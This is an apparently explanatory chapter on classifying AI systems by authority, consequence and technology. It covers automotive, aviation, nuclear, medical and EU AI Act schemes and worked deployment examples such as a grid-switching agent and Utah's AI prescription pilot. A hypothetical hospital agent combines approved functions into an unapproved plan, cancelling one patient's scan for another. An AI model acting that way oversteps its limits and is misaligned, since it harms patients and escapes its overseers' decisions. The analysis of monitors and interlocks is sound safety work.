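Regulators mostly classify AI systems by authority, consequence or type of technology rather than by capability. Authority is how much a system may decide or do without a person's approval, and consequence is the harm a failure could cause. Schemes based on technology classify a system by how far engineers can assure that kind of AI with existing methods.

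A system can rank high on one basis and low on another. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route around the house but can cause little more than minor damage, such as a chipped skirting board.

### Authority on the road, in the air and at nuclear sites

The best-known levels of authority are those for driving. SAE International, an engineering society, defines them in its standard J3016. The table follows the 2021 edition.

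| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | When the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver is already in control |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver takes over |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver takes over |
| 3 | System | System | Driver takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | System | System | System brings the car to a safe stop |
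| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System brings the car to a safe stop |

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on test results. A prototype designed to drive without anyone's help is at Level 4 even while a safety driver sits behind the wheel. One car can have features at different levels, such as Level 3 in motorway traffic and Level 2 elsewhere.

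EASA uses a similar idea for aviation. Its 2024 concept paper, which sets out guidance that may later become rules, has three main levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
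| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Full | Sets up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to land |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person steps in after an alert | Limited | Drones whose operator can end a flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A drone that nobody supervises |

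*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) places its own tool, HaGen, at Level 1A because experts review every output. HaGen uses a language model to suggest hazards for safety analysts to consider, and it would be at Level 1A regardless of how capable that model was.

An aircraft system's EASA level stays the same throughout a flight, even if the pilot takes back control. A system with several functions gets the highest level that any of them reaches, and an applicant who is unsure has to assume the higher level.

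Adelard proposes four levels for AI systems at nuclear sites. An "information" system retrieves or summarises plant data without suggesting what to do. An "advice" system suggests actions, which an operator must accept before they are carried out. A "limited control" system takes simple, narrow actions, such as adjusting one valve up to a fixed limit, and an operator can intervene. A "full autonomy" system plans complex sequences of actions that affect several connected systems.

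As with the weld inspection tool, engineers can list the main ways a system with limited control could fail. They can't do this for a fully autonomous system, so a monitor may only be able to react once the plant is in an unsafe state. Adelard therefore recommends developing assurance methods for the levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

Two systems at the same level can still differ greatly. A tool that finds the right maintenance manual and one that summarises a week of sensor readings both provide information, but Adelard expects the summarising tool to be much harder to justify.

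### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Comments closed on 10 March 2026.

EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 that would apply this general framework to individual parts of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). By 10 September, EASA had not issued it and had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). An airline that refers to a system's EASA level is therefore using a classification that is not yet part of binding rules.

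The draft third edition of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3. A person may supervise a Level 3 system remotely or be absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, describes two alternatives to continuous human monitoring. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI.

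Delegated oversight is a form of runtime monitoring, so it needs its own failure rate. Under remote oversight, the person gets no alert if the AI fails without detecting a problem.

The draft also adds a Level 0, for AI that analyses information in the background without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. It includes large language models but excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA considers impossible to certify at present.

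### Consequence in aviation

Aviation also assigns development assurance levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. The levels match the severity categories used to set the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The table shows how many objectives developers must meet at each level under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives |
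|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of Level A's objectives, compared with 18 of Level B's. The same runway-recognition neural network would be at Level E if it served a passenger's entertainment screen, but might be at Level A if it guided the landing.

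EASA keeps this classification separate from its AI levels and uses both to decide how much evidence an applicant needs. A Level 1B system that advises a pilot during an emergency may need more evidence than a Level 3B drone that photographs an empty field.

Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA would also initially restrict components trained on labelled examples to Level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data to Level D. It explained that experience was limited and that some of the methods needed for the most critical uses did not yet exist.

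Under the 2026 draft, AI that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. EASA calls this principle net safety benefit. Under the 2024 ceiling, EASA would not accept a component at level B, but it might if this principle lowered the level to C.

There is a good argument for this. If a regulator rejects a collision warning because it sometimes fails, pilots may be left with no warning at all. But the benefit has to be real, and a lower assurance level means less checking of the component meant to provide it. The draft partly addresses this by allowing "shadow operations", in which a system processes data from real flights without controlling them, so its developers can measure the benefit first.

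### Consequence in medicine

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published four risk categories for medical software in 2014, with Category IV the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how directly the software's output determines what happens next.

| Patient's situation | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
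|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it provides background for a decision, and drives care if it guides the next step, for example by identifying which patients a doctor should see first. Software belongs in the last column if someone will act on its output immediately to treat or diagnose a patient. An app that warns of mild hay fever and an app that detects strokes may use the same kind of model, but a mistake in stroke detection can leave a patient paralysed.

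The categories are not law in themselves. The European Union and the United States each have their own legal classes for medical devices, which determine what approval a manufacturer needs.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two main ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs outside approval under certain EU product laws. It can also have a use in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For critical infrastructure, the list covers only safety components, such as AI that monitors water pressure.

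According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for these eight areas but did not change them.

Software in the high-risk class can cause very different amounts of harm, from wrongly refusing someone a loan to cutting off a city's gas. A power company can therefore use the class to identify its legal duties, but not to determine how low the failure rate has to be.

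Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its authority. A provider can argue that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance when it only prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

Lawmakers can also change a system's class while the technology stays the same. In May 2026 they took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate rules for machinery, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The injuries a machine can cause do not depend on which law covers it. Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, give the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a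 colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages.

The Act does classify general-purpose models by capability, as the European Parliament's research service notes. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, but a hospital that uses the model still has to work out whether its own application is high-risk.

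### Technology: the matrix in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, took a different approach in TR 5469, their January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The report classifies AI by both its role and how well existing methods can assure it.

Suppose the safety function is to stop a factory press when a hand enters it. The AI could have any of six roles:

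| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | Recognises a hand on camera and stops the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Checks the hand sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | Helps to write the software that stops the press |
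| B2 | Used only in development, with no such effect on decisions | Drafts a list of tests for engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Sets the speed of the press |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Counts finished parts on a separate computer |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III technology, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The two classifications combine as follows:

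| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C: the AI can affect the safety function | Use existing safety standards | Add methods chosen for the AI and its role | No adequate methods known |
| D: the AI cannot affect it | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI |

A short decision tree that an engineer can read and check in full might be in Class I. A neural network that recognises hands might be in Class II if statistical tests, checks on the training data and a simple guard together reduce the risk enough. A language model that planned the press's movements itself would probably be in Class III today.

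The factory can still use the language model as long as the model stays in role D. Showing that the separation works is the hard part. If staff start adjusting the speed of the press based on the model's count of finished parts, the model has moved to role C, even though its software has not changed.

The boundary between Classes II and III is a matter of judgement. Adelard doubts that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone, which would put many neural networks in Class III for demanding safety functions. The weld inspection tool fits Class II better, because a 90 per cent detection target is low enough to test. New methods for verifying neural networks could also move some of them from Class III to Class II.

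A technical report can only give information, but ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can set requirements. Its three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, were all still drafts in 2025. A supplier that claims its product complies with TS 22440 should therefore state which draft or edition it used.

### One X-ray tool, two jobs

The hypothetical tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays could work as an adviser or alone. As an adviser, it would mark suspicious films and suggest a finding, but a radiologist would still read every film. If it worked alone, it would send its report to the ward without a radiologist reading the film. Oxipit's ChestLink, which gained European approval in 2022, already works alone to a limited extent, reporting on X-rays it classifies as normal and leaving the rest to radiologists.

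| Scheme | Basis | Adviser | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelard's levels | Authority | Advice | Limited control |
| Medical-software categories | Mainly consequence | III | IV |
| EU AI Act | Mainly consequence | High-risk | High-risk |
| TR 5469 usage level | Role in the safety function | A2 | A1 |
| TR 5469 class | Technology | II | II |

Adelard's level rises because no person has to accept the tool's finding. It rises only to limited control because the tool can only report a film as healthy or not. The AI Act class stays the same because, in either role, software that helps to diagnose a collapsed lung generally needs outside approval as a medical device. The technology class stays the same because the neural network has not changed. TR 5469 covers safety functions in electrical and electronic control systems, so it applies here by analogy.

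The medical category rises from III to IV because the output now diagnoses a collapsed lung, which can be a critical condition, instead of helping to set the radiologist's priorities. A missed collapse is equally dangerous to the patient in both cases, so the scheme takes some account of authority, although it is mainly based on consequence.

None of the entries in the table depends on how many collapsed lungs the tool finds. The table would stay the same if a new version found 99 per cent instead of 90, or if the hospital began to use the tool on films from portable machines, where it misses a quarter of collapsed lungs.

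### Advice that is always followed

Suppose the hospital's documents describe the X-ray tool as an adviser. It gives the wrong result on 20 of 1,000 films, and the radiologists change its result on five. Even if all five changes were corrections, they accepted 15 wrong results. In practice, the tool's result was final in nearly every case.

As with the pharmacist, the way to tell whether the staff are still checking is to measure how many of the tool's mistakes they catch. A high acceptance rate does not prove that they have stopped, since even the best radiologist would accept every result from a tool that was always right.

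Adelard's definition of advice requires operators to review and interpret the output. On a strict reading, a tool no longer belongs at that level if its users approve everything without looking. But a developer usually assigns the level before anyone has used the tool, and the level may go unreviewed when users' habits change. Adelard notes that staff can come to trust a system because it did well on simple cases, and then rely on it for cases it handles badly.

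EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, proposes matching assurance effort to how much people rely on the AI. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. If staff use the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This approach handles the X-ray example better than a fixed level of authority does, provided that someone measures whether the verification happens.

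### A car that needs its driver within seconds

At SAE Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car requests it. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, the car normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts an emergency stop. At 130 km an hour, the regulation's maximum speed, a car travels about 360 metres in that time.

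Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control, but not all. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those drivers knew they were in an experiment, and an urgent warning would probably have made them faster. But drivers also need longer to understand the traffic than to take hold of the wheel.

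If the driver does not respond, the car slows down and stops. This is much of what a Level 4 car would do, but the car remains at Level 3 because its design depends on a driver who is ready to take over. A car stopped in a motorway lane can be a hazard, which the driver is supposed to prevent by taking over.

The example also shows why levels from different schemes do not correspond. SAE's Level 3 requires a person in the car, but an aircraft system at EASA's Level 3B has no supervisor. The closest EASA match for the car is Level 3A, in which a person steps in after an alert.

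### One agent with several functions

A hospital's booking agent could be at every one of Adelard's levels in a single morning:

| What the agent does | Adelard's level |
|---|---|
| Tells a patient the time of an appointment | Information |
| Suggests which clinic suits a patient | Advice |
| Moves one appointment within fixed rules | Limited control |
| Responds to a broken scanner by rearranging operations, beds and ambulances | Full autonomy |

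Adelard accepts that one model or agent may span several levels. EASA's rule would assign such an agent only the highest of them. This is cautious, but it gives the same label to an agent that rearranges operations every day and one that has done so once. EASA also warns applicants against splitting a system into many small functions, because they may then give it too high a level based on one step that nobody was meant to supervise.

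Grading each function separately gives more detail but can miss what the functions do together. Suppose the hospital has approved two functions for the agent, cancelling appointments and offering free slots to other patients, each as limited control. The agent could combine them and cancel one patient's scan to make room for someone else, a plan nobody approved even though each step is within its rules.

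The agent's legal class can also change when the hospital adds a function. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, but not outpatient appointment booking. If the hospital starts using the agent for triage in its emergency department, the agent becomes high-risk even though its language model is the same.

### Do higher numbers mean better systems?

SAE warns in J3016 that a higher level does not mean that a system is better or more sophisticated. People often misread numbered levels as scores for quality.

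Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer through city streets, junctions and motorways, but it is at Level 2 because a driver has to watch the road throughout. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, was at Level 3 because the driver could look away while it was driving, although it initially worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 km an hour.

A company can also raise a system's level without improving the system. The X-ray tool moves from advice to limited control when the hospital assigns its radiologist to other work. If buyers treat the higher level as a sign of quality, suppliers have a reason to remove human checks.

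In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels drew too much attention to the machine and too little to how people and machines work together. It wanted designers to state which decisions belong to the person and which to the computer, and to allow this division to change between phases of a mission. A drone might fly itself to an area, for example, but need an operator's decision before every strike.

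*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a separate scale for robots, from T0 to T5, that grades how well evidence supports trust in them. At T0, nobody has backed up any claim that the robot is trustworthy enough to deploy. At T5, the organisation has a process for checking whether the evidence still justifies the robot's authority as the robot and its surroundings change. A T level is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a level of authority, and a company could not raise it merely by removing a supervisor. But it only summarises the evidence, so a buyer would still have to read the evidence to learn which tasks and conditions it covers.

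The best defence of authority levels is that they allocate responsibility. A driver who reads a newspaper at Level 2 is at fault, but a Level 3 driver may read until the car requests help, so the manufacturer cannot blame them for failing to notice a lorry before then. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in a similar way, though it does not use SAE's numbers. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible instead. EASA likewise considers that Levels 1 and 2 leave existing accountability unchanged, while Level 3 will require new arrangements.

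A system's automation level does not always determine who is to blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The crash involved Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and the driver had looked down for a dropped phone.

Assigning responsibility to a person is also fair only if the person can do what it requires. A hospital that calls its X-ray tool an adviser makes the radiologist answerable for every film, but a radiologist with 1,000 films to read in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. A system's level does not show whether the human role is feasible. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

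## From classification to a deployment decision

A published level tempts a deployer to argue that "this system has reached level L, so it may do task T". For example, a power company might reason that an agent can finish software tasks that take a person a week, so it may switch lines on the grid. The conclusion follows only if four more premises are true:

1. The level predicts how well the system will do this task.
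2. The failure rate on the task is tolerable, given the harm a failure would cause.
3. Conditions in use will stay within those the evidence covers.
4. Something will catch the remaining failures or limit the harm they do.

We accept a similar argument about human drivers. A driving test of about 40 minutes is far too short to measure a crash rate, but the examiner can rely on what people have in common. A learner who stops for cyclists will almost certainly recognise a child in a Halloween costume. We cannot assume the same of an AI system that passed a test with no such child in it.

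Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework for AI that does clinical work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A licence could require more than an exam, which alone would not supply the missing premises. One licensing model in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, adds a "digital residency" under state monitoring and continuing enforcement.

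### Classes set the burden of proof

Classes help a deployer decide how much evidence to ask for. The harm a failure could cause determines how low the failure rate must be. The system's authority determines whether that rate applies to the AI alone or to the AI together with a supervisor. The type of technology affects which methods can produce the evidence. The deployer then uses the evidence to decide whether to deploy the system.

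Suppose a power company uses the same language model in two tools. The first drafts next month's maintenance schedule, which engineers revise, and the second opens circuit breakers. The model's capability level is the same in both, but a few weeks of trials may be enough for the scheduling tool, even if it makes several mistakes. For the switching tool, the company may have to show that it causes harm less than once in a million decisions.

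Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends setting reliability thresholds according to use. A chatbot that handles payments would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. The researchers want NIST to publish guidance that links each use to a required level of reliability, as safety integrity levels link consequences to failure rates.

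A deployer can't lower the reliability threshold just because a person approves the agent's output, although some would allow it. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Three rules for deciding what is acceptable

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists check 10,000 prescriptions a year and miss 50 serious errors. An AI tool that replaced the check would miss 25. Adding a second automatic check would cost £100,000 a year and cut the number to five. The hospital's decision depends on its acceptance rule:

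| Acceptance rule | AI tool alone (25 missed) | AI tool with second check (5 missed) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 missed errors a year | Reject | Accept |
| At least as safe as the people replaced | Accept | Accept |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Reject, because the second check is affordable | Accept, unless another worthwhile precaution remains |

Aviation sets **a fixed maximum failure rate** of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppliers know the target before they start, and nobody can relax it to suit a particular product. The best objection is that the rule ignores how well the alternative performs. If the second check were unavailable, the hospital would reject a tool that misses 25 errors and keep an arrangement that misses 50.

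Requiring a system to be **at least as safe as the people it replaces** avoids that mistake. French railways have long used a similar principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. But a lower total can hide a worse outcome for some people. If 20 of the 25 errors the tool missed affected children, and the pharmacists had missed only five such errors, the hospital would have made its care safer for adults but missed four times as many errors affecting children. The hospital can check for this by comparing the results for each group separately, though small groups take longer to provide enough cases.

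Under **as low as reasonably practicable**, the decision depends on what each precaution would cost and achieve. The second check prevents 20 errors for £100,000, or £5,000 each, which is cheap if such an error can put a patient in intensive care. But someone has to estimate how much each precaution helps, and for AI this is often unknown. If the second check failed on many of the same cases as the tool and prevented only five errors, the cost would be £20,000 each. A company that did not want to pay for the check would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate of the benefit.

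These rules work better together. HSE, for instance, combines reasonable practicability with a ceiling on risk. In all but exceptional cases, it treats a risk imposed on a member of the public as intolerable if the chance of death exceeds about one in 10,000 a year. A deployer could use a ceiling to exclude the worst systems, a comparison with current practice to justify making a change, and reasonable practicability to decide which safeguards to add.

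### A worked example: switching on a power grid

All figures in this example are invented. A power company wants an agent to make 20 switching decisions a day, such as which line to disconnect for repairs. The company will tolerate one harmful error a century, meaning one that cuts off customers or damages equipment. The agent would make 730,500 decisions in that time, so the limit is about 1.4 harmful errors per million decisions.

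Testing the agent alone would require about 2.2 million decisions without a harmful error, according to the rule of three. This would take about 300 years at 20 decisions a day.

The company therefore adds an interlock, which calculates the effect of each action and blocks any that would overload a line or cut off customers. Suppose the interlock misses one harmful error in 1,000, whatever kind of error the agent makes. The agent is then allowed one harmful error in about 730 decisions. A run of about 2,190 decisions without a harmful error, which takes 110 days, supports the claim that the agent stays within this limit.

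The agent has no control during the trial. It proposes actions, but the engineers make their own decisions and record whether each proposal would have done harm. If the agent makes one harmful proposal, the trial has to last about 173 days instead.

The 110 days support only the claim about the agent. To support the claim about the interlock, the company has to plant about 3,000 realistic errors, and the interlock has to block them all. If the company has 95 per cent confidence in each claim, it can be only 90 per cent confident that both are true. To reach 95 per cent for both together, it could raise the confidence in each to 97.5 per cent, which takes about 2,700 decisions (135 days) for the agent and 3,700 planted errors for the interlock.

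A trial that starts in April ends before the first ice storm, so the company could give the agent control only in weather like that of the trial, or repeat the trial in winter. The engineers' decisions also took effect during the trial, so the agent never had to deal with the results of its own switching. A simulator can partly fill this gap.

The agent's errors and the interlock's could be correlated, for example if both use the same digital map of the grid. Suppose one in 20 of the agent's errors comes from a mistake in that map, such as a disconnected line marked as live, and the interlock misses all of those. It would then miss about 5.1 per cent of harmful errors instead of 0.1 per cent. An agent that only just met the target for its own errors would cause about 51 harmful errors a century, or about one every two years.

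| Arrangement | Error-free decisions needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2.2 million | 300 years |
| Agent with independent interlock | 2,190 | 110 days |
| Agent with interlock that shares its map | 112,000 | 15 years |

Giving the interlock its own sensors on the lines would help far more than a longer trial. The planted errors also need to include mistakes in the map. Otherwise, the interlock will pass its test and the company won't learn of the problem.

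If the supplier updates the model, the trial results apply only to the old version. If the supplier released an update every three months and the company installed each one, no trial would finish. The company could leave the old version in control while the new one goes through its own trial. Replaying recorded situations is faster, but engineers still have to judge each new proposal.

Updating the agent can also undermine the evidence for the interlock, even if the interlock stays the same. Suppose the new agent makes half as many errors, but they are less obvious, so the interlock misses one in 20 of them instead of one in 1,000. Harmful errors would then be 25 times as common as before (½ × 50). Adelard considers it likely to be infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning in service, because the company would have to show that every possible change in the model's behaviour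 is safe.

### Authority in stages: Utah's prescription pilot

A deployer can also give a system authority gradually, as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescription-renewal software from Doctronic, a health technology company. A state programme lets officials temporarily waive rules that would otherwise forbid its use. The pilot began in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

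The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI checks the details against a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

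| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, again without a numerical threshold. Officials can therefore use their judgement, but neither doctors nor the company can tell in advance what result would stop the pilot from advancing.

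The patient numbers are also small for the authority at stake. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. At that rate, with one request per patient, phases one and two would produce about 900 renewals. If none were seriously harmful, the state could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious harm was at most one in 300. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 renewals, again with none seriously harmful.

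The list of drugs is so long that phase one averages little more than one patient per drug. It runs from vitamin C to rivaroxaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding if a mistake is made. A good use of classification would be to group the drugs by the harm a wrong renewal could do and require more cases for the dangerous ones.

**The results.** Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages that TechTarget reports for the first five months give these numbers:

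| AI's decision | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought this too cautious) |

Under phase three, the 65 prescriptions in the upper right would have gone to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. Not all of them would necessarily have harmed the patient, since doctors often disagree with each other about such requests. According to Utah's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. About three months into the pilot, the state also reported that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

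Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favourable result, with at least one of two doctors finding the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some.

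The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, a doctor reading its notes might see nothing wrong. Having a doctor separately interview a sample of patients would test for such omissions. In addition, the doctors reviewing the renewals worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it began, and argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every prescription. That is a good reason to continue phase one, but it does not address the board's concern about what comes later.

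The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems, and opposes any move to autonomous renewals until those studies are done. This objection is convincing given how Doctronic's doctors produced the agreement figures.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add drugs to the list and could tune the system to pass fewer cases to doctors. Such tuning would probably reduce the number of overcautious decisions from 87, but it could also increase the number of doubtful renewals from 65, so the system should return to an earlier phase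 if it is tuned this way.

In July, Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in August the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare also reported that doctors would check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two, whereas the agreement requires them to check every case. By October the state's programme included pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

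Phase three would be slow to detect a problem. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals a month and five are harmful. If doctors review a random 10 per cent, they have a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). At 5 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent. Drawing more of the sample from renewals of the dangerous drugs would raise the chance of seeing the most serious mistakes.

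### Taking authority away

Before granting a system authority, a deployer should decide the conditions under which it will withdraw that authority. By the time an incident occurs, managers may depend on the system and look for reasons to keep it running.

For the grid agent, waiting for a harmful error would be far too slow, since the target is one a century. The errors that the interlock blocks give an earlier warning. An agent exactly at its limit would have about ten of these a year, and would have four or more in a single month only about 1 per cent of the time. If the agent became ten times worse, it would have four or more in about 97 per cent of months. The company could therefore adopt rules like these:

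| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The interlock blocks four or more real errors in a month | Engineers take over switching and investigate |
| The interlock or one of its sensors fails | The agent may propose actions but not carry them out |
| The weather goes beyond that of the trial | Engineers take over until it passes |
| The supplier changes the model | The new version starts a trial without control |
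| A harmful error gets through | The agent stops, and the company reviews the whole assurance case |

An engineer has to check each block, because some will be false alarms. Restoring a system's authority should require new evidence as well as a repair, because the repair may not work. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing school buses after an update meant to prevent this.

Withdrawal can also be partial. Utah has removed one drug from Doctronic's list while continuing with the rest. Ending the whole pilot would be fairly easy, since either side can end the agreement at any time and patients can still ask a doctor for a renewal.

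A power company may find it much harder to operate without AI if it has replaced the staff who used to do the switching. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, including electricity and telecommunications. A blackout could disable the data centre that hosts the grid agent just when the company needs it, so engineers have to be able to run the grid by hand. They can keep that ability by doing the switching themselves for a few days every month, which is much less disruptive than discovering during a blackout that nobody remembers how.

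### Who decides: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers and deployers may disagree about whether a system is ready. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

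Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. His objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that today's best models were not reliable enough to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

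The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance, which is illegal, or for weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces operate. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March.

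On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. After that ruling, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

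Each side had a good point. A use can be lawful even if the system fails at it one time in ten, so "all lawful purposes" does not establish that the system is reliable enough. A supplier knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe, as a tyre maker may refuse to supply road tyres for a racing car. But Anthropic does not see the missions or the other safeguards around its model, and voters cannot remove its managers. One supplier's refusal also does not determine whether a weapon gets built, because the armed forces can buy from another.

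In Utah, by contrast, the company and the state agreed, and the doctors on the licensing board had only an advisory role. Perrone reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the pilot. The state has since set up a joint working group with the licensing board. People who understand the harm a failure could do should be able to challenge the evidence before a system gets more authority, whoever makes the final decision.

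### The cost of refusing

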